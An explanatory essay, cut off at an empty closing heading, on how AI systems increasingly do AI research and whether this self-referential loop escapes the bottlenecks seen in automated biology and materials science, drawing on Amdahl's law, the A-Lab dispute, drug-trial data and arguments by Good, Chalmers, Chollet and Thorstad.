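# AI research as a science whose results improve its own researchers

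## How AI systems are built, and what automating the work involves

In automated AI research, AI systems do a substantial part of the work of research on AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. If a system finds a better way to train AI models, its developers may use that method to train its successor, which may then be a better researcher. AI systems also do research in other fields, such as biology and materials science, but finding a new battery material, for example, doesn't make a system better at finding the next one.

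People who automated parts of the natural sciences learned to look for the bottleneck, the input or step that limits the whole process because more of the other inputs cannot make up for it. When software proposes candidate materials faster, more of them wait for a laboratory to make and test them. AI research might avoid this problem, since its results can make the researchers themselves more capable, but it might also have slow steps of its own. Finding any such steps requires knowing how developers build an AI model and which parts of that work AI systems have taken over.

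*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, applies the word "automated" to any use of AI that accelerates the field's progress. This definition covers everything from a chatbot correcting a line of code to full automation, in which AI systems drive the entire process. The automation that companies described in late 2026 falls between these two extremes.

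### From an idea to a working AI researcher

Frontier models, the most capable models of their time, are neural networks, which are very long calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, rather than an engineer setting them by hand. It changes them a little at a time in whatever direction improves the model's score on some task, and by the end they hold what the model has learned. Researchers work on everything around that process, including the design of the network, the data, the training procedure and the software that divides the calculation among thousands of chips.

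A new model starts as a collection of ideas for improving the old one, most of them modest. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, describes the daily work as a search for small and medium-sized gains, such as a change to the architecture that lets a model learn more from the same data, a better dataset, or faster tooling. "Recursive self-improvement" can mean anything from AI helping to improve AI to AI building its successor alone. People need almost no computing power to come up with ideas. They need to know what others have tried and have a sense of what is worth trying next, which researchers call taste and which still comes mostly from people.

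Testing the idea takes computing power, so researchers start with small models. They train one with the change and one without it, then compare the two. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A test model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴, or 50,000 times as many. AI systems now do much of the work at this step, especially writing and debugging the code.

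A gain at small scale may shrink or disappear at a larger one, so researchers retest promising ideas on bigger models and in longer runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an example in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, compared with about 23% for two human researchers. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Larger tests also compete for chips, and people decide which tests get them. According to Hyperdimensional, a researcher with a new direction may spend months refining it, winning over colleagues and persuading management to grant the computing power.

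Developers combine the changes that survive into one large training run. Its first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data, much of it text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training software adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. People choose the training recipe and decide when to commit the chips. After that the calculation mostly runs by itself, but somebody has to watch it because chips fail and a run can become unstable. AI agents have begun to take over this monitoring, and they also trace faults. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and Claude tried one environment setting after another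 until it isolated the debugging flag responsible.

A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet very useful as an assistant or a researcher. Post-training adjusts the weights further, partly by training the model to imitate good answers and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The chips must therefore generate the attempts before they can update the weights. People decide what the model should be good at and what counts as success, but models increasingly create the tasks and grade the attempts. Toner and colleagues describe an employee at a frontier company who used internal AI tools to produce around a thousand new practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself.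 They also report that developers use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions.

Developers then evaluate the model. They run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a set way of scoring the answers. They also probe it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and let staff try it on real work. Computers run the tests and do much of the scoring, but people decide whether to release the model, train it further or hold it back. Developers also run smaller evaluations at every earlier step, because an experiment is useful only if somebody can tell whether the change helped.

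Even a finished model only turns an input into an output. To work as a researcher, it needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn it into an agent. An agent is a system that acts, observes the result and repeats this until it reaches a stopping point. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that people can inspect and edit a scaffold from outside, and that the agent can edit it too. These edits don't change the model's weights, so a better scaffold can go into use within minutes of being written, while a better pretraining method reaches these agents only after another large training run.

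Real projects are less orderly than this sequence. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the nonprofit research group Epoch AI, attempts to list the field's tasks and sorts more than sixty of them under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI decided against sorting them by stage of model development, partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments occur in every stage. The steps also depend on one another, so bottlenecks can form. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a process in which capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and a failure at any one of them can hold up the rest.

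### Three uses of computing power

An AI company uses computing power, or compute, for three purposes. Training compute produces the model the company intends to release, and includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Experimental compute is used to try out ideas, from the smallest comparison to the final test before a large training run. Inference compute runs finished models for customers and, increasingly, for the company's own research.

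Automated research uses both inference compute and experimental compute. An AI researcher uses inference compute whenever it reads, plans or writes code. Running a model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token, a third of what training on that token would take, so a single agent uses little compute compared with a training run. Many agents together can use a lot, however. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The experiments that such agents propose also need experimental compute, just as a person's would. If a company doubles its AI researchers without adding chips, it has to take the extra inference compute from other uses, which may leave less for the experiments those researchers want to run.

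AI companies readily move chips from one job to another. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. The chips moved between families of models rather than from training to inference, so the episode is only indirect evidence about the three-way split. But it suggests that computing power freed from one project is seldom idle for long.

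### What AI systems do, and what people still decide

OpenAI describes its automation goals as job titles. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* traces them to October 2025, when Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least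 one human intervention.

The agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that agents working on their own succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the software that runs finished models. Ideas still come mainly from people. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), which draws on the same update. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, pretraining researchers described working ideas out in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another claimed the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers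 in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Credit is hard to divide when an idea develops in conversation, and a few interviews about two models are weak evidence of a trend.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction between carrying out work and choosing its goal. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and in engineering it can often find the method once a person has supplied the goal. In research, Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal. Similarly, in the study of weak supervisors, the agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. In September Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, using a scale by Epoch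 AI that runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 3, "collaborates", it does large chunks under close direction. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it, Reuters reported. These figures are shares of the work and don't measure how much faster the research goes as a result. They also come from the companies themselves, and Toner and colleagues note that the public depends almost entirely on such voluntary and patchy releases.

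### Two opposed answers

People draw opposite conclusions from this. Some hold that the lessons of the natural sciences don't apply to AI research because of self-reference, meaning that the field's results make its own researchers more capable. Smarter software cannot make a biologist's cells grow faster. But an AI system that helps build its successor may hand the work to a system that is better at the steps that caused the delay, including choosing goals, which people now do. Toner and colleagues describe a version of this view in which bottlenecks do appear but faster progress soon overcomes them. Anthropic argues that gains could compound even if Claude never develops good research taste. It says that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that a person who only sets directions can steer far more of that work than before.

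Others expect the same delays to return in other places. In *Science at the Frontier*, a study of academic scientists who use ChatGPT, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) make the general point that gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. In AI research, the delays would come from training runs, the supply of chips, or the people who must judge the results, rather than from laboratory experiments. This has already happened in part. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck once the company was producing much more code. The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe did not settle the matter, because each side could explain the other's evidence. Rapid automation may only mean that the tasks easiest to specify and score were automated first, and the next model may overcome an obstacle that looks permanent. The two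 sides do differ over how long a discovery takes to produce a better researcher, and whether that improvement is large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of making the next discovery.

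## What automated biology and materials science showed about bottlenecks

People who expect the same delays to return start by arguing that if AI speeds up only a few steps of research, the other steps will soon take up most of the time. Making the fast steps even faster then saves very little.

### Amdahl's law

The usual form of this argument comes from the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who proposed it in 1967, as *Kernelization of Discrete Optimization Problems on Parallel Architectures* (2022) recounts. It gives the most that a program can gain from running on many processors when one part of it has to run on a single processor. Suppose that a share p of the original time goes to work that becomes s times faster. Then, for the whole job:

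speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

*Statistical considerations on limitations of supercomputers* (2017) points out that the law concerns the time an activity takes and isn't specific to computer code. It therefore applies to a research project too. A project might take 100 days, with 90 days of design and analysis and 10 days in the laboratory. If AI makes the design and analysis 10 times faster, they take 9 days and the project takes 19, which is 5.3 times faster. The laboratory work, originally a tenth of the project, then takes up more than half of it. If AI makes the design and analysis 100 times faster, the project still takes 10.9 days. It can never run more than 10 times faster, because the 10 days in the laboratory remain.

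*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents. The slow share is the part of a task new enough to need human thought, which adding agents does not speed up. The paper also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, by which people use extra capacity to do more work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. A team with a 19-day project could run several such projects at once if it had enough laboratory space.

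The formula also treats the length of the slow step as fixed, but AI could shorten that step by choosing better which tests to run. If the 10 days in the laboratory consist of ten one-day tests, and better predictions make eight of them unnecessary, the project takes 11 days and runs 9 times faster. Biology and materials science have produced some evidence on whether this happens.

### Protein structures and drug trials

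A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which strongly affects how the protein works. Biologists used to find the shape by experiment, often by growing crystals of the protein and scattering X-rays off them, which could take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In 2020 the organisers of the CASP contest tested it on proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. For many proteins, researchers could now get a usable structure without waiting for an experiment.

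Drug developers still had to wait for almost everything else. A structure can help a chemist design a molecule that binds to the protein, but it doesn't show whether binding will help a patient or what else the molecule will do in the body. Developers learn this by testing the molecule in cells, animals and people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, estimates in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that growing cells or waiting for a reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human experiments often take years. If finding a structure took one year of a twelve-year drug programme, removing that year would make the programme only 9% faster.

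AI systems now help design the drugs as well. Insilico Medicine, for example, took about 18 months to get from a biological target for a lung disease to a candidate drug, which it chose in early 2021. It published a randomised trial with early signs of benefit in 2025, more than four years later. The trial's 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks, so most of that time went on preparing, approving, recruiting for and analysing this trial and the safety studies before it.

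Phase I clinical trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, usually in a small number of people, and Phase II trials look for signs that it works in patients. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) examined the pipelines of biotech companies built around AI. Their success rate was 80–90% in Phase I, compared with a historical average of 40–65%, but about 40% in Phase II, close to the usual industry rate.

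These are small samples. By December 2023, 24 of the molecules had completed Phase I and 21 had succeeded, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*. With so few, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 68% and 97%. The group also included existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and these may pass a safety trial more easily because people have taken them before.

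Still, the pattern makes sense, because chemists can estimate safety and absorption from data on earlier molecules, but often learn only from trials in patients whether they targeted the right protein. In *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, Dubach argues that AI is good at designing safe, well-absorbed molecules, and describes Phase II as a wall. If both success rates held up, about 35% of AI-discovered candidates would get through the two phases, compared with 16–26% of other candidates, assuming the same Phase II rate. Companies would need fewer candidates per success, but each trial would take as long as before.

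### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, an automated materials science laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders and has published its procedure in detail. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run. The team started from compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable, meaning that they shouldn't break down into other compounds. Filtering left 432 candidates, of which 146 looked stable in air, and the team chose 57 with ingredients that were easy to obtain.

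Software trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes for each target compound. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Other software used the X-ray pattern to estimate which compounds the sample contained. If less than half of the sample was the target, an algorithm proposed another recipe and the robots tried again.

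Mixing took 9 minutes and the X-ray scan took 8, but heating took much longer. The furnace warmed each batch slowly to 300 °C, so that some ingredients could react before they evaporated, then heated it faster and held it at the final temperature for four hours. A sample heated to 1,000 °C therefore spent about seven hours in the furnace before it began to cool. The laboratory had four furnaces, each with room for eight samples, and it completed 353 recipes, or about 21 a day.

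Only 30% of the recipes produced their target. Of the 17 targets that the laboratory never obtained, 11 involved reactions that were too slow, and two of them formed after researchers reground the samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures. The software saved some furnace time by recording 88 reactions between pairs of compounds and skipping recipes that would only repeat a known path. This could rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes for a target.

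The original A-Lab paper claimed 41 "novel" compounds from 58 targets. Within days of its publication in November 2023, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned both the identification of the compounds and their novelty. He and colleagues from Princeton then went through the results one by one. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

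Much of Leeman and colleagues' case concerns disorder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for instance, can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms randomly occupy the same set of positions. The calculations behind the A-Lab's targets gave every element its own positions, so a known mixture could appear in the database as a new, ordered compound. They judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. They also found the automated reading of the X-ray patterns unreliable. Chemistry World (2024) reported that Palgrave compared it to the work of a complete novice.

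Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 that a person could certainly do a better analysis, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* to the paper, explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They had reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also dropped one target because it had been in the training data by mistake, so the corrected result is 36 of 57.

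This is less conclusive than it seems, because the team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success and its critics don't. But both sides accept that the robots carried out the syntheses, and the team no longer claims that the products were new to science. The experiments took 17 days, but establishing what they had produced took more than two years.

### Automated laboratories in 2025 and 2026

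Laboratories have become faster since then. Radical AI, where Ceder is chief science officer, can make and characterise more than 25 alloys a day, according to Rock-Torcivia's *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (2026). PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make light-emitting nanomaterials brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية*. This speed was possible because the reactions took place in tiny flowing droplets, a method that would not help a chemist who has to bake a powder for hours.

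At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), robots let researchers do 5 to 10 times more experiments than they could by hand, but preparation became the bottleneck. Setting up a single experiment could take weeks because a scientist and an engineer had to translate it into steps the robot could perform. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* presents AutoLabs, a group of AI agents that does this translation. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system that goes further and builds the robot skills and workflows a new experiment needs. The demonstration, which made tiny semiconductor crystals called quantum dots, still involved 8 hours at 60 °C.

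Laboratories have become faster but have not caught up with AI's predictions. AI has identified millions of compounds that should be stable, but researchers had made only several hundred of them when the review *From prediction to realization* appeared in 2026. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) concludes that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery.

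Many of the predictions may also be wrong. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable. Only three formed a predicted ordered structure and were new compounds. Ten others came out as disordered versions. Three more were compounds that other scientists had already reported, which the team discovered only when it searched the literature again.

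Results elsewhere vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of its 16 predicted compounds and another that made none of its 15. The successful group had stayed within a single chemical family, where chemists already have good intuitions about what is stable. A laboratory already working at capacity gains little from a longer list of candidates, but a more accurate list would spare it many failed experiments.

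### What limits the returns to intelligence

In his essay, Amodei tries to work out in general what very capable AI could and could not speed up. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and asks how much a task gains from a little more intelligence when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He suggests that a shortage of something else will likewise eventually limit what more intelligence can add, and he names five possibilities.

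One bottleneck is the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and chemical reactions take time and many experiments have to follow one another. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. Some systems are also so inherently complex that even a far more intelligent observer could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Human constraints include the law, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits. Physical laws also impose limits, such as how many transistors fit on a chip before they become unreliable.

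Amodei expects most of these limits, apart from physical law, to loosen with time. An AI system might help develop a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment, or improve the way trials are run. He also thinks much of the delay in biology came from a shortage of ideas. Biologists have known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. From cases like this, he guesses more talented researchers could increase the rate of such major discoveries tenfold or more. A list of famous successes leaves out the clever ideas that failed in the laboratory, but his argument is a fair objection to the view that experiments caused all the delay.

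Amodei is more cautious about AI that improves itself. He thinks this will probably happen but will affect the other sciences less than people imagine, because they will still face the other limits. A commenter in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, doubts that anyone can be confident these limits are unavoidable. Because AI research doesn't require growing cells or recruiting patients, we can infer little about it from either position.

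### Three kinds of delay

The cases above mix three kinds of delay, which need different remedies.

Some steps take a fixed time. The A-Lab's samples needed hours in a furnace, and testing whether a drug works over a year takes at least a year. Extra money can pay to run many such tests at once, but it can't shorten any of them. This matters most when each test depends on the result of the last. Ten rounds of a one-week experiment take at least ten weeks, unless researchers find a way to use fewer rounds or switch to a faster method, as PoLARIS did with its droplets. In AI research, the obvious candidate for such a step is a training run that lasts for weeks.

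Other steps are limited by a scarce input. With eight furnaces instead of four, the A-Lab could have tested about twice as many recipes, although each sample would have taken as long. At PNNL, the scarce input was the time of people who understood both the experiment and the robot. In a drug trial, it may be suitable patients. More money often helps, at least until something else runs short. AI researchers may run short of experimental compute in the same way.

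In the third kind of delay, researchers learn late whether a result is real. A drug can pass every safety test and then fail to help anyone in Phase II, and the A-Lab's software could report a success that a chemist would later reject. More or faster furnaces would only have produced doubtful results more quickly. The remedy is an earlier test that reliably predicts the final answer, such as checking AlphaFold's predictions against known protein structures. In AI research, small-scale gains that disappear in larger models cause this kind of delay.

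Relieving one delay can make another worse. The A-Lab held its samples at full temperature for only four hours, which freed the furnaces sooner, but many reactions probably did not finish. The resulting mixtures were harder for the software to identify.

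## What it means for a science to improve its own researchers

The A-Lab's software used the reactions it had recorded to choose later recipes, so the lab's results fed back into the system that had produced them. But the software did not get better at reading X-ray patterns or at deciding which compounds were worth making. Limited feedback like this is common in science, and a useful definition of self-reference has to distinguish it from what may happen in AI research.

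### Three conditions

A self-referential field makes its own researchers more capable, whether they are people or AI agents. An agent here includes both its weights and its scaffold. For a result to have this effect in full, it has to meet three conditions:

1. Somebody can put the result into the researcher directly. A better training method changes the weights of the next model, while a better microscope changes only what a biologist can see.
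2. The result raises research ability in general, across the steps of the field's work, instead of improving one instrument or one task.
3. The improved researcher goes back to work in the same field, where it can produce the next improvement.

"In general" is a weaker condition than it may seem. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shows that a runaway process needs only a "self-amplifying" capacity, which can be narrower than intelligence. A capacity is self-amplifying if increasing it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming ability might be enough, he suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its economic models between narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In these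 models, only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. An AI system could therefore meet the condition even if it was hopeless at biology or at running a business, provided that it was good at AI research as a whole.

Automated biology also benefits from better AI, because biologists can use stronger models in the agents that plan their experiments. But the agents' discoveries about cells can't be used to work out how to train a better model, so the biologists have to wait for AI researchers to produce the next one. Discoveries in other sciences can still improve AI indirectly. A successful drug earns money that could pay for chips, and a new material might one day lead to better chips, but the drug has to be sold and the chips manufactured first.

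A field can also become more self-referential over time. In 2015, people did nearly all the research on AI. A better training method gave them a better model to study but barely changed their own abilities. In 2026, the same discovery could improve the systems that write most of the code at Anthropic. AI research is self-referential only to the extent that AI systems do it. People still choose the goals, and a new model improves their abilities much less.

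### Cases that are hard to place

Many technologies help to produce their own next version without meeting all three conditions.

| Result | Goes into the researcher? | Raises general research ability? | Researcher returns to the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper gene sequencing | No | No | Yes |
| Chip-design software that runs on chips it helped to design | Only into a tool | No | Yes |
| A compiler that compiles itself | Only into a tool | No | Yes |
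| A drug that improves scientists' thinking | Yes | Yes | Only if they study such drugs |
| A scaffold that helps only with coding | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Gene sequencing is the simplest of these cases. Cheaper sequencing sped up much of biology, and biologists used the time and money they saved to do more biology. But a sequencer is an instrument that gives biologists more data without making them better at deciding what to do with it.

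Chip-design software comes closer. Engineers use it to arrange billions of transistors, and it runs on chips that its earlier versions helped to design, so a faster chip shortens the calculations for the next one. The engineers still decide what to build, and they think no faster than before. If AI did their part as well, the whole designer would get faster. Chalmers considers this case, in which human-level AI designs new processors and then runs on them. But he treats speed and intelligence as separate, and a faster designer would still have to wait for a factory to make each chip.

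A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a chip can carry out. Many compilers can translate their own source code. Suppose the developers add a new method for making programs run faster, and translate the new source code with the old compiler. The resulting compiler can apply the new method but doesn't yet run faster itself, because the old compiler translated it. When they use this new compiler to translate the same source code again, they get one that runs faster. A third round produces the same program as the second. This feedback loop stops there because the compiler only applies methods that people have thought of. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably have feedback effects, so we learn little from the existence of a loop alone.

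A drug that made people think better would meet the first two conditions. It would meet the third if pharmacologists took it and then used their improved minds to design a better drug. Chalmers discusses this possibility along with surgery, genetic changes and brain implants, and says that enhanced people might find methods of enhancement that nobody could find before. He expects the speed of biological tissue and the architecture of the brain to limit the process. It would also start slowly, because each new version would need testing in people. Biology could therefore be self-referential in principle, but no known drug has a large enough effect, whereas AI developers can already change the systems that work for them and copy the change to thousands of agents.

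The coding scaffold is the most relevant case because much of the actual progress looks like it. Developers can install it in an AI researcher within minutes, and the researcher then resumes its research. Coding is part of every stage of that research, so the scaffold is more than a better instrument. But it doesn't make the researcher better at choosing experiments or recognising that a result is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues model a related situation, in which AI can improve only one of two algorithms that a system needs. If each uses half of the computing power, making one of them ten times more efficient cuts the total to 55%. Further improvements to that algorithm cannot cut the total below half. They call this a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI begins to improve the other algorithm too.

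### The argument that no lasting limit remains

People who think that AI research escapes the lessons of the natural sciences often rely on an argument with this form:

1. Bottlenecks limit a science because automation speeds up only a fixed share of the work.
2. In AI research, the output makes the researcher more able.
3. A more able researcher can take over or shorten some of the work that is still slow.
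4. The slow share therefore keeps shrinking, and no lasting limit remains.

In terms of Amdahl's law, the argument is that the automated share p should rise with each generation of models. If people still do 10% of the original work, automation can make the research at most 10 times faster. If each new model then automates half of the remaining human work, the maximum rises to 20 times, then 40, then 80, without limit.

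But the slow share could also fall from 10% to 6%, then 4%, 3% and 2.5%, approaching 2% but never going below it. Each model would still be more able than the last and remove some of the delay, but the research could never become more than 50 times faster. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that no part of the work stays slow however much the researcher improves. A training run that has to last several weeks might be such a part, unless better researchers also find a way to shorten it.

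Better predictions already let chemists skip some experiments, and a stronger general-purpose model can reduce the share of slow work in biology as well as in AI research. But AI researchers, unlike biologists, can produce the stronger model themselves.

### Where the argument comes from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early version of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

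Good assumed a machine that already does all intellectual work better than people, so he didn't have to consider whether slower human work would hold it back. In 2026 the dispute is about systems that are very good at some steps and poor at others. Even for Good's machine, "unquestionably" seems too strong, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

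Chalmers's more detailed version of the argument depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people have a design ability of 100 and can build a system with an ability of 110. That system is 10% more able than its designers, so by the thesis it can build one at least 10% more able than itself, with an ability of at least 121. If this continues, ability reaches 100 times the human level within 49 generations.

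Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail. A 10% increase in ability might lead to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that ability would never get much beyond 121. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of the objections about intelligence itself, but he finds the proportionality thesis fairly plausible. He argues that small differences in design ability can have large results, since Alan Turing helped to create the computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This example is only weak support, because it compares two people at one time, when a great invention was within reach, and doesn't show how much harder the next invention would have been for a slightly better Turing.

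Chalmers says superintelligence will follow only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. Defeaters include disasters, a lack of motivation, deliberate prevention and limited resources. He remarks that most feedback loops in nature stop because something such as energy becomes scarce, although he expects the foreseeable supply of energy to last for many generations of AI. A shortage of chips for experiments would probably count as a limited resource. Chalmers therefore sets aside much of what the comparison with biology is about. His argument supports the claim that better researchers could design still better ones, but it doesn't establish how long each generation would take or what resources it would need.

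### Does science already improve itself?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, answered Good in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that science already improves itself, because scientists use knowledge and tools from earlier science, yet it advances at a steady pace. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expected intelligence to keep growing linearly as civilisation and AI advance. He also doubted that brains are what limits people. In a summary quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he calls our environment the current bottleneck and says that human intelligence is largely outside the brain.

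Chollet can accept that AI research makes its researchers more able, but he disputes that more able researchers would face less delay. If the delay comes from the researchers' surroundings, greater ability may do little to shorten it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded within weeks in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower. Yudkowsky replied that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. The example counts against Chollet, because a difference in brains helped people change the surroundings that had limited them. But people also needed thousands of years of accumulated culture, which is close to Chollet's own point. Yudkowsky added that a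 person from 1517 might regard the civilisation of 2017 as magic. Science made that progress in five centuries, while human brains hardly changed.

He also called self-improvement "only one input" into gains in capability, and mentioned recent rapid progress in AI systems that play Go, none of which had redesigned itself. This is a fair reason to expect that AI could advance quickly even without a feedback loop, but it doesn't help show that the loop would remove bottlenecks.

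A more direct answer to Chollet is that science has greatly improved scientists' knowledge and tools but not their brains. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, separate intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. They note that human intelligence has changed little. Almost all the improvement that Chollet describes was therefore in techne. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, regards the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is roughly how much extra thinking a system gains when it uses its existing thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. The history of science provides little evidence about this return, because scientists have never been able to build such minds.

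This weakens Chollet's analogy but doesn't show that the return is high. Part of his argument still holds, because an AI researcher also depends on its surroundings, including chips, data and people who check its work. Science has also needed increasing research effort to keep its steady pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found this pattern behind steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Some of each improvement in AI researchers may therefore be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

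*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines one version of a more ambitious claim, in which recursive self-improvement makes the general intelligence of artificial agents grow at an accelerating rate, leading to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad argues that supporters have not justified the growth they assume. His reasons are that good ideas become harder to find, one bottleneck can hold up a process even when everything else improves, and physical resources are finite. He also argues that huge increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in intelligence.

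That last objection is about how much the output improves the researcher's ability. The others, like Chollet's, are about whether greater ability would remove the remaining delays. But Thorstad could be right that there will be no discontinuity, and self-reference could still make AI research several times faster. An argument against the strongest version of a claim doesn't rule out the weaker ones, and the usual term for this process covers several of them.

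### Four claims called recursive self-improvement

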